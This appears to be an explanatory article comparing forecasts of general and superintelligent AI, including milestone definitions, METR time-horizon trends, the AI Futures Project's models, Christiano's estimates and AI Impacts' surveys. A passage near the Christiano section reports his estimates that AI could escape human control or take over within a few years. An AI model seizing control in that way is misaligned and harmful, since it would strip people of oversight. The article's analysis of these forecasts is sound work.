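# Forecasts of general and superintelligent AI, and how their timing compares with commercial deployment

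## What is being forecast, and how to read a date

Forecasts of general and superintelligent AI estimate when machines will match people across most intellectual work, and when they will far surpass them. AI researchers, professional forecasters, economists and AI companies all publish such estimates, and the dates run from next year to the next century. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research at some point in 2027. In a spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put general AI at 2050. Companies already sell AI on a large scale, and separate forecasts cover when those sales will show up in output, wages and jobs.

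Forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ partly because the forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are dating different events. A reader can account for the second difference from the definitions alone.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI performs one kind of task: a chess program plays chess and cannot draft a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people at nearly all of it. Neither term has an agreed threshold, as the broadcaster NDTV noted in its report of a talk by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist. (Lawyers have had to care about this too, because a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI had a clause about AGI.)

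Today's systems do not fit neatly into these levels. A large language model writes software, translates and answers legal questions, so it is hardly narrow. Turner called AI capabilities "spiky". He said OpenAI's internal models had needed only a few hours to solve several mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and he considers such systems already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics. They can still fall short on common sense. Earlier models were uneven too. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* described an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Yet leading models of that period miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

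Because of spikiness, people who agree on how each ability will progress can still give very different dates for AGI. Someone who reserves the term for a system with no weak spots is in effect predicting when the last ability will arrive, so their date can be much later than that of someone who requires only a high average.

### What counts as arrival

Forecasters try to get round the vague words by writing tests. An undemanding one comes from a public forecasting website. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* counts a single unified system that can do four things:

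- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score 90% on Winograd puzzles, which test common sense through ambiguous sentences;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

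"Unified" rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The system has to be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

The site's harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to unmask the machine. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions and average 90% on a broad set of expert questions. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* also lists a score of 90% on programming problems at job-interview level. Copies differ on whether the system also needs 75% in every subject. In autumn 2025, the page for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), showed estimates of October 2027 for that question and June 2033 for the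 harder one, a gap of more than five years between two things that are both called general AI.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical forecast from a small research group, mostly avoids the term AGI and instead forecasts dates for a series of narrower events. One is the arrival of an Automated Coder, which exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Because this definition compares losing the engineers with losing the AI, human engineers might still be better at some coding tasks when the company reaches that point.

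A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for research as a whole, in that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Unlike a SAR, an Automated Coder may lack "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Under the model's formal definition, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States.

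The 2050 date refers to a different event and comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. LEAP defines AGI as a "commercially available AI system" that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance. The system must do this in every sector, on at least 90% of the economically valuable desk tasks in each job. It must also have an "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor", where inference means running a finished model. The panel forecasts the year in which most panelists will agree that such a system exists, so the date depends partly on the panelists' future judgment. A footnote on the same page gives the standard as "top human performance",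 which leaves some doubt about what respondents had in mind.

The two milestones in a 2023 survey of AI academics by the research group AI Impacts are the broadest. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The survey's median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The two milestones sound nearly equivalent, and much of the gap between the dates comes from wording.

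| Milestone | Range of work | Human standard | Physical work? | Limit on cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four fixed tests | A typical college-educated person | No | None |
| General AI (harder question) | Four fixed tests | At least some humans | Yes, one assembly job | None |
| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's coders, without AI | No | 5% of the company's computing power |
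| SAR | AI research, coding included | The best researchers, without AI | No | A further 1% for research decisions |
| TED-AI | 95% of US remote-work jobs | Top experts | No | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of the jobs |
| AGI (LEAP) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | No | Five times the cost of human labour |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
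| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |

By definition, a SAR qualifies as an Automated Coder, so Automated Coder cannot come later than SAR. HLMI and full automation of labour are the most demanding milestones because they include physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing as well as all desk work. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI are harder to rank against each other. LEAP's human standard is lower, since it is a very good professional, while TED-AI has to beat the top expert. But LEAP requires its standard to be met in every desk occupation, caps the price and requires a product for sale. A TED-AI running only inside its maker's data centre would therefore not count as AGI under LEAP's definition. Anthropic uses a different milestone, "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cites the company's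 definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.

One person with a consistent view of the technology can therefore give three different dates. Suppose she expects AI to run AI research by 2028 and to master every desk job at a reasonable price several years later, but doesn't expect capable, cheap robots until the 2050s. She would answer 2028 for SAR, 2035 for LEAP's question, and 2055 for HLMI. Quoted without their definitions, these answers would seem to contradict each other.

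Precise milestones help show where forecasters really disagree. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with late dates usually dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI. They think that progress beyond AI research will be held up by outside factors, such as the need to gather data in other fields. Such a person could accept that AI will automate AI research next year and still expect superintelligence to be far off. People also use the word "superintelligence" for different milestones. Tadepalli applies it to TED-AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, uses it broadly enough to include a SAR. The AI Futures Project reserves it for AI well beyond both, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all intellectual tasks.

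### Three dates for one technology

Zvi also distinguishes when a system with some capability will exist from when it will affect the physical world. A comparison with commercial deployment is easier with three separate dates: when a capability exists in a laboratory, when people and firms widely use it, and when its effects appear in output, wages and jobs.

Electric power shows how long a technology can be on sale before it has a large economic effect. Edison's Pearl Street station began selling electricity in lower Manhattan in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still drove only about a twentieth of the machinery in American factories, and they did not drive half of it until about 1920. The big gain in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor instead of running them all from a single steam engine through shafts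 and belts. Someone could therefore have said correctly in 1882 that electric power had arrived, and in 1900 that it had hardly affected factory output. The delay for AI could be shorter than these forty years, similar or longer.

Most of the milestones above belong to the first date. TED-AI clearly does, because its definition assumes the system has a large company's resources and three months to prepare, which excludes the obstacles that slow adoption in real firms. Even full automation of labour refers to what machines *could* do, so employers might keep human workers for years after it is reached. LEAP's AGI falls between the two dates, because the system must be on sale but no one needs to have bought it.

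### Medians, ranges and conditions

A forecaster's median date is the year by which she gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, not the year she thinks most likely. In August 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in a forecast he has since replaced, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The probability rises by roughly 15 percentage points a year between the first two dates and about one point a year between the last two. With a curve of that shape, the most likely year comes before the median, so "2030" alone would have been a poor summary of the forecast. The long tail reflects the possibility that current methods lack something important.

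Ranges matter just as much for late forecasts. LEAP's median of 2050 comes with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so it is not a reason to ignore the 2030s. The spread in a panel's forecasts reflects both each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions. A median of 2050 can come from experts who all give dates near mid-century, or from one group that gives much earlier dates and another that gives much later ones.

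Some forecasts give a date only on the condition that the event happens. LEAP's experts first estimated the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave the year, assuming that it happens. Their conditional forecast gives a 50% chance by 2050, so the unconditional chance by then is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Drawing a straight line between the published points, the unconditional chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

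These products are approximations, because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians. Take three invented experts:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Expert B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert C | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The median of the last column is 47.5%. Calculating the exact figure for the real panel would require the individual answers.

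The early forecasts have a different kind of condition. Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date for SAR "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the August forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, should give SAR a 45% chance overall. If there is a pause and SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, that outcome won't show whether the conditional forecast was right.

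### What time horizons and capabilities indices measure

Many of these forecasts extend a trend in one of two measurements. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks (chiefly in software), runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version that always gives a shorter time. In May 2026, METR's figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, meaning that the model succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take skilled people around three hours. The figure does not measure how long the model can keep working, and the model may need far less than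 three hours for such a task.

The measure has known faults. According to the AI Futures Project, the people who timed the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who timed the short ones, and the curve-fitting can occasionally lower a model's horizon when the model gets better at some of the tasks. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a computer can mark favour clean tasks, while real work is messier. It is also unclear which horizon corresponds to which milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, has wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would need a horizon of a hundred years. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and added two methods that do not use horizons.

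A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. Individual benchmarks are poor long-run records of progress because models soon approach full marks on the easy ones and score almost nothing on the hard ones. An index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The units are arbitrary. A rise of ten points shows that models have improved, and a steeper rise over time shows that they are improving faster, but no particular score marks the point at which a model can replace a researcher. To get from the index to a date for SAR, Lifland and colleagues also had to estimate how much each extra point speeds up AI research.

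## The case for superhuman AI researchers by 2027 or 2028

People who expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 or 2028 make two arguments. First, AI systems have improved along fairly regular trends for years, and another year or two on those trends would produce systems that can handle projects that take a skilled person a month or more. Second, AI seems to have begun speeding up its own development, in which case progress would be faster than the trends imply. The AI Futures Project has done the most to turn these arguments into dated forecasts. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, and Zvi hold related views but rely much less on mathematical models.

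### Extending the trend

The case usually starts with METR's time horizons. At 50% success, METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. In METR's longer series, which goes back to 2019, the doubling time was closer to seven months. The AI Futures Project backed a faster curve early on. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's newest models fell on that curve rather than on METR's seven-month line.

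A working month is about 167 hours, or 14 times Opus 4.6's horizon, so reaching it takes 3.8 doublings. Models would get there in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in spring 2028 if it takes seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, which means mid-2028 or mid-2030 at the same rates. The exact pace therefore matters more the longer the projects a SAR has to manage.

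All four dates assume a 50% success rate, but a company wouldn't replace its researchers with a system that fails at half its projects. Horizons are much shorter under a stricter standard. METR put Mythos's at at least 16 hours at 50% but only about three hours at 80%. A working month at 80% is 5.8 doublings from Mythos's release in April 2026, which means about March 2028 at the fast pace and summer 2029 at the slow one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a still stricter standard, Daniel Kokotajlo's median requirement for an Automated Coder, which was a year-long task at 80%. Doubling steadily every four months, horizons would not reach that length until 2029, so his date of mid-2028 needed the doublings to speed up.

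METR's tasks are also well specified, and the measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% horizon around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. On tasks drawn at random from AI companies' internal work, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. If the internal tasks are the right guide to a SAR, this delays each date by only four to six months at the fast pace. Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger and widening. He points to OpenAI's data on its own work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Redwood does not see the gap growing quickly. Whether the gap is widening matters more than its size today, because a gap that keeps widening would make the whole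 extrapolation misleading instead of just delaying the dates by a few months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An extrapolation that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months passes that limit in less than two months.

On Epoch's index, which can still measure the newest models, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch found that the pace had already risen from about 8 points a year to about 15 in spring 2024, so it has changed little since then. The newer claim of acceleration comes from Anthropic's own index, which includes the company's unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the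 internal models rule that reading out, but very few people outside Anthropic can check them. The two indices could both be right, because Epoch's frontier follows the best model from any company and Anthropic's follows one company.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model includes the feedback from better AI to faster AI research, which a straight extrapolation leaves out. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better software. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has gone up tenfold. In the August version, every tenfold rise adds a fixed number of points on Epoch's index. The AI Futures Project put the index at 161 at the time, rising by 15 points a year.

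The next input to the model is the level of effective compute at which an Automated Coder arrives. This estimate is based on three anchors (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue), and each author chose how much weight to give them.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1. A simple published version of this method can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

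That date depends heavily on the starting value. Employees' answers averaged 4x in a survey Anthropic ran in April. Starting from 4x and keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers gives autumn 2027. METR's experiment with software developers found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks that is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x gives spring 2029.

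The growth rate is even shakier. Lifland and colleagues took it largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That implies a doubling about every two months, which they lengthened to three and a half because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five, in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. In response to the worry about self-reports, Lifland and colleagues say that employees' optimism would have to be growing quickly to produce such a rise. But the two surveys are not very comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey about a different model.

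The revenue anchor uses revenue as evidence of capability. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder, then use this relationship to find the corresponding score. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers, and that the relationship may not stay exponential. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow soon.

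Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and say they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

After the Automated Coder, research taste matters most in the model. AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and the model measures it against the spread among human researchers, with top researchers' taste worth about four times a median researcher's. Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland disagree about how fast it rises. On the model's scale, their median estimates for the slope are 3, 2.69 and 2.3 respectively. Lifland raised his from 2.1 after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.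 According to Halstead, preliminary results from that group put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers.

Better coding and better taste then speed up software research, which raises effective compute, which produces better AI. In the model, this loop is limited because experiments still need computing power and an improvement now has to go through a training run before it helps. Critics think these limits are stronger than the forecasters assume. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step of AI progress has cost more than the one before and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Lifland worries instead that the model assumes training data will improve in step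 with algorithms, and he made his own dates a little later for that reason.

### From AI 2027 to August 2026

The project's best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, is a story published in April 2025 that follows a fictional company month by month. In the passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, the company has 400,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher working together by November 2027. Some of the authors' medians were later than the story's dates. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder) was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028.

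That model's developers replaced it in December 2025 with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Over the next eight months their dates moved earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

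| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | None given | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | None given | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a new version of METR's series, added newly tested models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, although METR had measured nothing new about what an Automated Coder needs.

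The August medians are more than two years apart, but the early ends of the ranges are close together. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, five months before Lifland's 10% date. The late ends are much further apart. Kokotajlo reached 90% by April 2030 and Halstead by 2050, two decades before Lifland. All three thought AI might automate coding within a year, but they disagreed about how likely it was that something would block it for decades.

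### The November update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts much further. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that the use of AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much stronger claim than saying that AI makes employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In August, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

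Besides moving their dates for a SAR to 2027, the authors put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They tried several ways of getting from METR's findings to a date:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
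| Extend the rise in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model to match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The taste, labour and automation-level methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so by the authors' reasoning these forecasts err on the late side. Davidson's model is biased towards early dates because it assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating loop, which sceptics doubt. On that assumption, it gives superintelligence in about a year.

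The filtered model gives the most dramatic date. It takes runs of the existing model with many combinations of settings, keeps only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and records when they produce a SAR. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May made the dates later, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the runs that met the first condition.

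Filtering on new evidence is reasonable, but here it means relying on a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just made a badly wrong prediction. The forecasters looked for the cause by considering different settings and changes to the model's structure, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. An obvious possible cause is that in December 2025 they lowered the speed-up they expected before full automation of coding. METR's estimate concerns the same quantity. Until they know what went wrong, there is little reason to trust the remaining runs' predictions.

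The input is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.24x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had already expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so the low end of METR's range would fit his forecast. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves because, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the findings, agreed that the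 debate needs much more and much better evidence.

Another weakness of the labour-uplift method is that it relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive with it. Over the same period, the company's AI improved at roughly twice its old rate. Either the employees are overestimating, or most of their extra output doesn't lead to better models. Either way, the 12x figure is a poor guide to how close Anthropic is to replacing its researchers.

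All of these methods were also chosen after METR published, and most use the same few figures from one company. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore much less impressive than if separate teams had reached that date from different data.

### Christiano's one-in-three

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. By superintelligence he means systems "much better than humans at almost everything", a higher bar than a SAR. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

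He changed his mind in the autumn because of METR's assessment and how well AI had begun to do on research problems in mathematics and computer science, according to the excerpts in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a report on the second of his three Hinton Lectures, he argues that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than people had seen in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it. The result could be ten years of AI progress in one year.

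The analogy may be weak because results in AI research are often harder to check than results in mathematics. A mathematician can often check a finished proof without running an experiment, and software can check a formal proof automatically. Testing a new training method may take a large and expensive training run. Redwood's twentyfold gap suggests that AI does best where results are easy to check, so mathematics is probably close to the most favourable case. Still, much AI research consists of small experiments with measurable results, and Christiano's argument requires only part of the jump to carry over for progress to speed up a lot.

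He also puts the risk of losing control of AI over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. In the lectures he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. These estimates combine a forecast of capability with a separate judgement about whether people could control such systems, so someone could accept his one-in-three capability forecast and still reject his estimates of risk.

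His one-in-three estimate is just below the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range, though his milestone is harder and his deadline is about six weeks earlier. It also implies that superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year, which headlines about AI overthrowing the government can obscure.

### Short of even odds

Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks METR's findings should have surprised people less than they did, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their internal progress for months. He also thinks some of the forecasters who changed their forecasts so much in November should have done so earlier, and that some went too far and began to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.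 In *AI #194*, he advises preparing both for an upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life looking mostly normal.

Some doubters are closer to this view than the public argument suggests. In late November Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI improving AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel (2026), who hosted them for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, both agreed that this was not a huge difference.

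## The case for later dates: expert surveys and forecasting panels

The forecasts of 2027 and 2028 come from a small number of people, many of whom read each other's work and rely on the same data. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of AI researchers have usually produced dates nearer the middle of the century. Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Their milestone was lower than the ones AI Impacts uses because it only required machines to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

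### The survey of December 2024

For the fourth and latest round of its survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the response rate as 10%, or 2,052 people. AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, analysed 1,580 sets of answers, and published the results in September 2026. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date is five years earlier than in the 2023 round.

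| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date was 2061 in the first round, in 2016. It barely moved over the next six years, then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six in 2023, so the groups are not strictly comparable.

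A low response rate matters if the people who reply hold unusual views. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations describe the topic vaguely and offer payment, so that they don't attract only people with strong opinions. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect HLMI earlier, which would make the published date slightly too late. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented as well, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. These staff have seen unreleased models that academics haven't, although they have a financial interest in the technology.

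Half of the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The others give their probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Up to 2023, the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data and found that the choice of curve made little difference to the results, but the method of averaging made a large one. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the one high estimate raises their mean to 35%, while their median is 10%. For later years, a few people who think the event is centuries away pull the mean below the median. On the averaged curve for full automation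 of labour, the probability passes 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Individual researchers' estimates of the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. A date such as 2116 is therefore when the average of the two groups crosses 50%, and perhaps few researchers would have picked it themselves.

### Two questions with nearly the same answer

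High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, those machines should also be able to do every occupation, so full automation of labour should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or sooner. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put it 69 years later. AI Impacts assigns people to most of its questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to more sceptical researchers getting the question about occupations.

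One difference between the two questions is that the HLMI forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, assume that science continues without disruption, while the full automation forecasts do not. Someone who expects a major war or a long ban on AI research could reasonably give a later date for full automation. But most respondents would have to expect a very long disruption for this to explain the 69-year gap.

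The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace workers in particular jobs, such as surgeons and retail salespeople. Thinking about a surgeon brings to mind steady hands, frightened patients and emergencies, while "every task" may suggest things people do at a computer. If so, respondents have thought more carefully about the later date, the one for full automation.

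Another possibility is that respondents take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the gap this way and treats full automation as a milestone that requires economic deployment. AI Impacts instead asked whether machines *could be built* to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. But if specialists reviewing the survey can read the question as being about deployment, hurried respondents could have too.

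AI Impacts' researchers do not know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio, though they think the definitions and wording may account for part of it. The gap also appeared in the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), when the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years away.

A second wording effect comes from whether people have to name a year or a probability. These are the median answers from 2023:

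| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| Full automation of labour | 70 | 2% |

If the form of the question made no difference, the upper right-hand figure would be about 50%. But respondents who were asked for probabilities did not give HLMI a 50% chance until 40 years ahead. The same survey could therefore have produced a date of about 2043 or 2063 for HLMI, depending on which half of the respondents was used.

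Adamczewski combined all the versions of the question and took the median at each year, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that people had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the one for full automation, so the survey was known for an earlier forecast than its full results implied. Combining the versions may not be right, though, because if many respondents misread one of the questions, their mistake carries into the final figure.

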